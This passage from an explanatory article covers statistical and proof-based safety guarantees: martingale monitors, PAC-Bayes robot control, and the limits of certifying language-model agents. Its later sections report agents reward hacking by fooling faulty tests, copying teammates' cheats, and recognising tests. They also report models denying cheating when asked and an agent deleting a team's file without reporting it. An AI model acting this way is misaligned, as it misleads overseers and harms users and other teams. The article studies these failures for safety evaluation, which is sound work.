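1 + λ · (B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t)).

The stake λ lies between 0 and 1/B(x_t), which keeps M from becoming negative. The monitor sets λ before the next state is observed, using a high value if B has been rising recently and zero if B has been falling. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so no rule for choosing λ can make M grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

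Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm during a run to at most α. If the monitor stops at its first alarm, the average of M when it stops is at most its starting value, 1. M is at least 1/α in every run with an alarm, so at most a fraction α of runs can have one. This bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds however long the run lasts and whenever an engineer decides to stop it. An ordinary 5% test repeated after every step would give many more false alarms.

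The guarantee applies to each run separately, so a thousand runs with a valid certificate and α = 5% could produce 50 false alarms on average. It covers only false alarms and does not limit how often the monitor misses a certificate that has failed. Suppose B rises steadily from its starting value B₀. Since λ is at most 1/B, each factor is at most the ratio of the new B to the old one, so M never exceeds B/B₀. If B₀ is 0.02, the largest allowed bets raise an alarm when B reaches 0.4. If B₀ is 0.1, M is at most 10 when B reaches 1, so a steady climb into the unsafe set produces no alarm beforehand. A valid certificate with B₀ = 0.1 allows one run in ten to become unsafe, so the missing alarm is not a defect of the betting rule.

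Cao and colleagues tested false alarms on two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, below the permitted 5%. They then tested a two-state system with a neural-network controller and a learned barrier they had shown to be invalid. The evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms. Without intervention, 42.9% of the runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

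### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In another test, a new disturbance that began at step 100 invalidated a previously valid barrier. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, but no run left the safe set.

Stopping helped in a test by Cao and colleagues with a simulated robot arm. A pre-trained network controlled the arm using camera images and a written task, and the researchers introduced faults such as rotating every command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When an alarm went off, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints. This reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180 faulty runs.

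In one run where the fault reversed the commands, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm would have left the box at step 206. At 20 steps per second, that is 2.6 seconds of warning. But under some of the faults, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds after the start and before enough evidence had built up to raise the alarm.

These results used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which speeds up alarms but weakens the guarantee. The table compares it with a constant threshold and with one that starts high and falls.

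| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe faulty runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts low | 27% | 76% | 11% |
| Constant | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Starts high | 10% | 35% | 36% |

None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm at any of these settings, but 30 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The data from stopped runs can also help repair the controller. Cao and colleagues used them to estimate how the arm responded to commands and corrected the network's output accordingly. The share of faulty runs that completed their task rose from 7% to 56%. An early alarm leaves less data for the repair. For one task with commands rotated by 137 or 180 degrees, the low threshold stopped the arm after 23 to 38 steps, and only 1 of 20 runs succeeded after the repair, compared with 16 of 20 with the constant threshold. A repaired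 controller is a new controller, so the engineer has to certify it again.

Stopping works for the arm because a locked arm stays where it is. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car needs room to brake. The car in the cruise-control example needs about 74 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, or about 300 metres if ice limits its braking force to 2,500 newtons. The change that invalidated the certificate may therefore have made the fallback unsafe too, so the engineer has to prove the fallback safe under both the original and the changed conditions.

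If an engineer has such a fallback and knows the states from which it is safe, the controller should switch to it whenever the next step might leave those states, as a safety filter does, even if the monitor has raised no alarm. An alarm is a reason to switch earlier and to stop relying on the certificate in later runs.

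## Do the guarantees reach AI agents in open-ended environments?

A robot that tidies strangers' homes or a language model that repairs a company's software works in an *open-ended environment*, where nobody can list in advance all the states, tasks and other actors that will matter. The guarantees for cars and pendulums depend on some mix of five assumptions: the engineer can measure the state, the system follows a fixed law, runs are independent and repeatable, test conditions match those in use, and somebody has written down which outcomes are unsafe. Barrier and Lyapunov certificates rely heavily on a measured state. Random sampling needs neither a measured state nor a formula for the dynamics, so it has the best chance of applying to such agents.

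### A guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats the whole environment as one random sample. The robot follows x⁺ = f(x, u; E), where E may be an arrangement of obstacles, a pattern of gusts or an object to grasp. Each run has a fixed length and a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The engineer has N environments drawn independently from one distribution, but doesn't need to write that distribution down. The robot will later meet a new environment from the same distribution.

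The engineer also uses these N environments to choose the controller. The scenario approach corrects for such reuse by counting adjustable weights, whereas PAC-Bayes theory measures how far training moved the choice from a starting point. Before seeing any environment, the engineer fixes a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, the *prior*. Training produces a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its controller. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N environments,

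C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

Here Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments, C(P) is the expected cost in a new one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the prior gives 50 controllers equal probability and training selects one that fails in 8% of 1,000 environments. The divergence is then ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ = 1%, the formula adds 8 percentage points, which bounds the failure rate in new environments at 16%. A tighter form of the bound, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported results, gives 13%.

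The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, although a poor prior makes the divergence large and the guarantee weak. This is an advantage over safe Bayesian optimisation, where a wrong guess for the kernel norm can make the guarantee false.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on three robots, each time with 99% confidence:

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
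|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground robot among obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same robot | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The same robot | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects with a neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Small drone, trained in simulation and then flown | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The drone result is the only one from hardware. It is consistent with the guarantee but adds little support, because 18 successes in 20 flights show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 72%. The 88.6% figure is for simulated obstacle fields and applies to the real drone only if the simulator is accurate. The drone also had no obstacle sensor. A motion-tracking system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a sensor would have measured.

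For the grasping arm, a direct test gives a higher guaranteed success rate than PAC-Bayes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured rate on 1,000 fresh objects supports a success rate of at least 77% with the same confidence. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the engineer has too little data to set some aside for a separate test. Its divergence penalty also improved the training. A network of the same design trained without the penalty succeeded on 78% of the fresh objects, below the measured rate.

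An extended version of the bound covers new environments from a different distribution, as long as its divergence from the training distribution stays within a chosen limit. In one simulation, the obstacles' average radius grew by 11 centimetres, which gave a divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% without the shift and 80.3% with it, although the robot succeeded in about 92% of the shifted environments. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate the divergence because they had chosen both distributions, but an engineer who sends a robot into unfamiliar homes can't, because the new distribution is unknown.

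The theorem doesn't require measuring the state, so the controller can work directly from camera images. It also allows for people who react to the robot, if E includes how they react. But the engineer must then determine how each candidate controller would have performed with the same people, which usually requires a simulator. The guarantee is also an average over environments, so the success rate in a particular home can be much lower. For example, a robot that always fails in one home out of ten and never fails in the others has a 90% success rate overall.

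### Measuring robots trained on large data sets

Many newer robots use networks trained on large collections of demonstrations, and engineers often have no simulator accurate enough to certify these networks. Each real trial takes minutes and needs someone to reset the scene, so researchers have recently been trying to draw valid conclusions from fewer trials.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies whether many simulated runs can supplement a few real ones. It aims to find a range that contains the robot's true average performance with a chosen probability, for any finite number of real runs. For example, suppose a simulator predicts success in 80% of 10,000 kitchens. An engineer tests the real robot in 100 of them, and it succeeds 5 percentage points less often than the simulator predicted for those 100, so the corrected estimate is 75%.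 If robot and simulator agree in 90% of the kitchens, this estimate is about as precise as one from 190 real runs. If they agree in only 80%, the simulator doesn't improve precision. In both cases the real runs correct the simulator's bias, so the engineer doesn't have to assume that the simulator is right.

Evaluators can also save trials by stopping early. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a procedure for comparing two robot controllers that lets the evaluator stop as soon as there is enough evidence, without raising the risk of a false conclusion. It accepts scores other than success or failure, such as partial progress, which can distinguish a robot that fails a five-step task at the first step from one that fails at the last. They validated the procedure on data from simulated and real robots. The procedure can show that one controller is better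 than another, but the better one may still be unsafe.

These methods assume that test environments are drawn independently from a distribution, and in practice the evaluator draws them from the kitchens and objects available for testing. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot controllers, cites work ranging from large trials on real robots to simulators that generate video. A learned video simulator can supply far more scenes than a laboratory, but it may make errors in the same unfamiliar rooms where the robot does.

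The failure limits that can be certified are also fairly loose. For example, 300 runs without a failure support a limit of 1%. A household robot that performs ten tasks a day could meet that limit and still fail once every ten days on average.

### An agent whose state is text

A language-model agent works in a loop, in which the model reads text, writes a command and reads the result until it marks the task as finished. In one respect, these methods suit such an agent better than a robot, because an engineer can reset its starting files exactly and run thousands of copies. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 20,111 such agents in 17 experiments.

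The agent's state, however, includes everything its next command depends on, such as all the text the model has read, the files it can open, and the websites, programs and people it deals with. An engineer can record the text exactly but cannot cover all the texts the model might read. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of just ten tokens, and an agent may read many thousands of tokens.

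Similar texts do not always lead to similar behaviour, which undermines a covering argument. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that fooled it, which the instructions forbade. Fooling the test is a form of *reward hacking*, or passing a check by exploiting its flaws. Agents with no view of other agents' work cheated in 4 of 68 cases. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, agents cheated in 30 of 68. Adding one true and innocent-looking sentence raised the rate from 6% to 44%, so any valid Lipschitz constant for this behaviour would be far too large to be useful.

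A network's internal activity gives another view of the state, at least for models with public weights. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scaled its output so that 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission to cheat. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. A barrier certificate would need a function of this internal activity that provably never crosses a set level, which is a much stronger requirement than correlating with permission, as the detector does.

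The law of motion does not stay fixed for long either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, lists three new models from Google and two from OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Each is a new controller and needs its own runs. Repeating the tests for every release is feasible with software, and Gray Swan does so.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, because it carries text from one task to the next. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing from teammates on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Tests that always begin with a fresh agent therefore miss some of the behaviour of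 an agent that has been working all day. The engineer can restart the agent for every task, or test whole working days and count each day as a single run.

### When one agent's failure causes another's

All the sampling bounds assume that one run does not influence the next. Agents that share files, messages or a record of finished work break this assumption, and Vaid measured by how much. The agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and the experiments varied what the record contained:

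| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because the agent worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones matter for certification. Suppose an engineer tests 300 agents one at a time, sees no cheating and concludes with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In a team of 16 independent agents with a 1% rate, there is a 15% chance that at least one cheats and almost no chance that most of them do. If 94% of the others copy the first cheat they see, there is a 15% chance that nearly the whole team cheats, and the average number of cheaters per team rises from 0.16 to more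 than 2. The engineer's test is valid for agents working alone, but its 1% bound doesn't apply to agents that copy each other.

Cheating also spread without any label of acceptance. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The strength of the dependence between agents therefore varies with the setting, and an engineer cannot correct for it with one number.

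Some models resist cheating even when they can see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. If those cases were independent, its rate of cheating on tasks of this kind would be at most about 3.5%, with 95% confidence. According to Vaid, another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another. Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

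Cheating has also spread among agents outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to change a theorem's meaning without changing its text, so that the checker accepted a trivial proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the false ones while looking for good technique. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that it is not yet clear how strongly cheating spreads in real incidents. In one case, agents probably found a message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. That objection does not apply to Vaid's main comparisons, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

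Dependence between agents can be handled by treating the whole group as one sample, as with the steps of a single trajectory. This is valid but leaves far fewer samples. If Vaid's 12 networks had shown no cheating, the 95% upper limit on the share of such networks with any cheating would be 22%, even though 3,072 agents took part.

### When the agent can recognise a test

Distribution shift takes an unusual form if the controller can tell a test from real use. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while the test was running. Engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a language model could acquire a similar one in training. The model reads its whole situation as text, and details such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to cheat may reveal that it is being tested.

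A sampling bound is weaker if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails at a rate p in the others and in real use. The evaluator measures a failure rate of (1 − r)p. If 300 runs without a failure put this rate below 1%, then p is below 1%/(1 − r). That limit is 2% for r = 50% and 10% for r = 90%. For r = 99% it is 100%, which doesn't constrain p at all. More runs lower the limit for a known r, but r is hard to establish because an agent may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it.

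Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Test conditions can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not recognise that it is being tested. Che and Wu (2026) show in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make an agent pursue a visible score, such as a balance or a performance dashboard, at the expense of its real task. The habit carries over to kinds of task the agent was not trained on. An evaluation without a dashboard could therefore miss a failure that appears as soon as a company installs one.

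A company can avoid the mismatch by letting the agent do real work and then auditing a random sample of it. The agent cannot tell which tasks the company will audit. If the tasks are independent and 300 audited ones show no failure, the 1% limit on the failure rate applies to actual use for as long as the work and the model stay the same. But the company learns about failures only after they happen, so this method suits work whose mistakes people can undo.

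### What twenty-five scenarios can show

Published failure rates for agents usually come from a set of tasks that somebody chose. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rate is the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Its researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that developers cannot train on them. In late 2026, the rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, and that the worst model cheated in 62.8% of runs.

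Differences this large are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on these tasks, but much weaker evidence of how often a given model will cheat in actual use. An average of 8% could come from an agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23, which would make it reliable for some jobs and useless for others.

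Repeating a scenario helps to distinguish these cases but does not add new scenarios. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of an agent's future tasks, and the agent never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks in which it cheats would be 11%. They are not a random sample, because researchers wrote them to reveal cheating, so the true rate in ordinary work could be lower or higher. Every model the UK institute tested cheated, whereas several models in the tracker almost never do, which shows how much the choice of tasks and models can matter.

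In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the inference that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is a sensible reason to distrust a model that cheats often, but it does not support trusting a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks. Such a model may have had little reason to cheat, and the statistics from those tasks place no limit on its behaviour when the task is hard, the deadline is short and a shortcut is available.

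### Writing down what "unsafe" means

For the car, a headway below 1.8 seconds was unsafe, and anyone could check it from two numbers. An agent's failures are harder to define. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent was supposed to delete files, but this deletion was harmful because another team was using the file, and a rule about permitted commands would not cover that.

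Users' complaints are similarly varied. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43% of the reports, destructive actions for 17% and reward hacking for 6%. The model rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe. The sample is far from random, because people post about what annoys them, but it shows what a definition of "unsafe" would have to cover. A program that detects overeagerness is much harder to write than one that detects a changed test file, because the same action may be helpful to one user and presumptuous to another.

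Evaluators can define a failure exactly by building it into the task. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and language models can both be unreliable judges of cheating, and plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Vaid's faulty tests work in a similar way. The resulting counts are trustworthy, but they cover only the planted shortcuts. Efroni also tests whether instructions can prevent exploits they do not address, which is closer to the problem in real use.

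### Proofs about a model of the world

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* think that sampling is too weak for powerful AI systems and that engineers should demand proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the approach into three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts on, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. A barrier certificate is a small example, with the car's equations as the world model and the headway rule as the specification.

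The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funds a programme along these lines. Ammann, the programme's director, writes in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

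The programme has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for proofs. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the director at the time said that the programme probably would not have found a suitable team to train the models, and that general AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities it needed.

This progress strengthens part of the case for proofs. As with neural barrier certificates, an untrusted AI system can search for a proof while a small trusted program checks the result. If AI makes proofs easy to find, the effort of proving is no longer the main obstacle.

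Most of the risk is then that the world model or the specification is wrong, and both are open to serious doubt. Majumdar and colleagues used sampled environments because they consider it unrealistic to assume an explicit model of the uncertainty in a robot's environment, even for a robot that only has to avoid obstacles. A model for the agent in the shared build cache would also have to include the other teams and their plans. No amount of data can rule out an unmodelled effect where nobody has sampled, as the bump argument showed for much simpler systems.

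Ammann's answer is to build uncertainty into the model. The programme's goal is models that can combine probabilities with *Knightian* uncertainty, where an engineer gives a range of possibilities, such as the set of systems consistent with a noisy log, but no probabilities within it. This makes a true model easier to write, but a range wide enough to contain the truth may rule out every useful action, just as a noise bound set too high can leave no gain to certify. Supporters expect AI to help people write models that are both true and narrow enough, while doubters expect the models to lack one of these properties. Ammann also proposes monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. How often these monitors raise an alarm in certified systems would be direct evidence on this dispute.

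The two sides are closer on specifications than they may seem. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools to help people write and audit them. One type of specification in the plan limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI system for everything that goes wrong, but someone still has to define harm. The agents that changed the meaning of a theorem show that a correct checker can approve a worthless proof if the statement itself is not secure. The doubters argue that people often discover what they should have specified only after something has gone wrong. Better auditing tools would reduce this problem, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

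### Proving a smaller thing

Another group of engineers would leave the AI system unverified and prove a property of a bounded component around it, such as the safety filter around the small wheeled robot's network. For a software agent, the component could be the program that carries out its commands. If a proof shows that no sequence of commands can make that program delete anything outside one folder, the guarantee holds whatever the language model writes, during a test or outside one, and whether or not other agents are cheating.

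Such a proof meets most of the five assumptions because an engineer designed the component. Its state is in the computer's memory, its law is its source code, and its specification concerns commands and files instead of human wishes. The assumptions about the hardware remain. Ammann cites a successful precedent from a US defence research programme. Verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown steeply with program size, and AI could help most with this.

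ARIA's recent choices point in the same direction. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include containing AI agents. The May plan also envisages physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers the combination. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can see this work as a first step towards richer world models, while people who doubt that such models are possible can support it as the most that proofs will achieve. They would disagree about what to do with an AI system that could cause harm beyond the components engineers know how to verify.

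A bounded component protects against a harm only if the harm has to pass through it in a form it can recognise. A verified folder restriction stops an agent from deleting another project's files. It does not stop Vaid's agents from cheating, because they cheat by writing code, which they are allowed to do. It also does not save the file in the shared build cache, because the agent had to delete files there. The engineers could add a rule that the agent may delete a file only after every team has released it, and prove that the component enforces the rule, but someone would first have to think of that rule.
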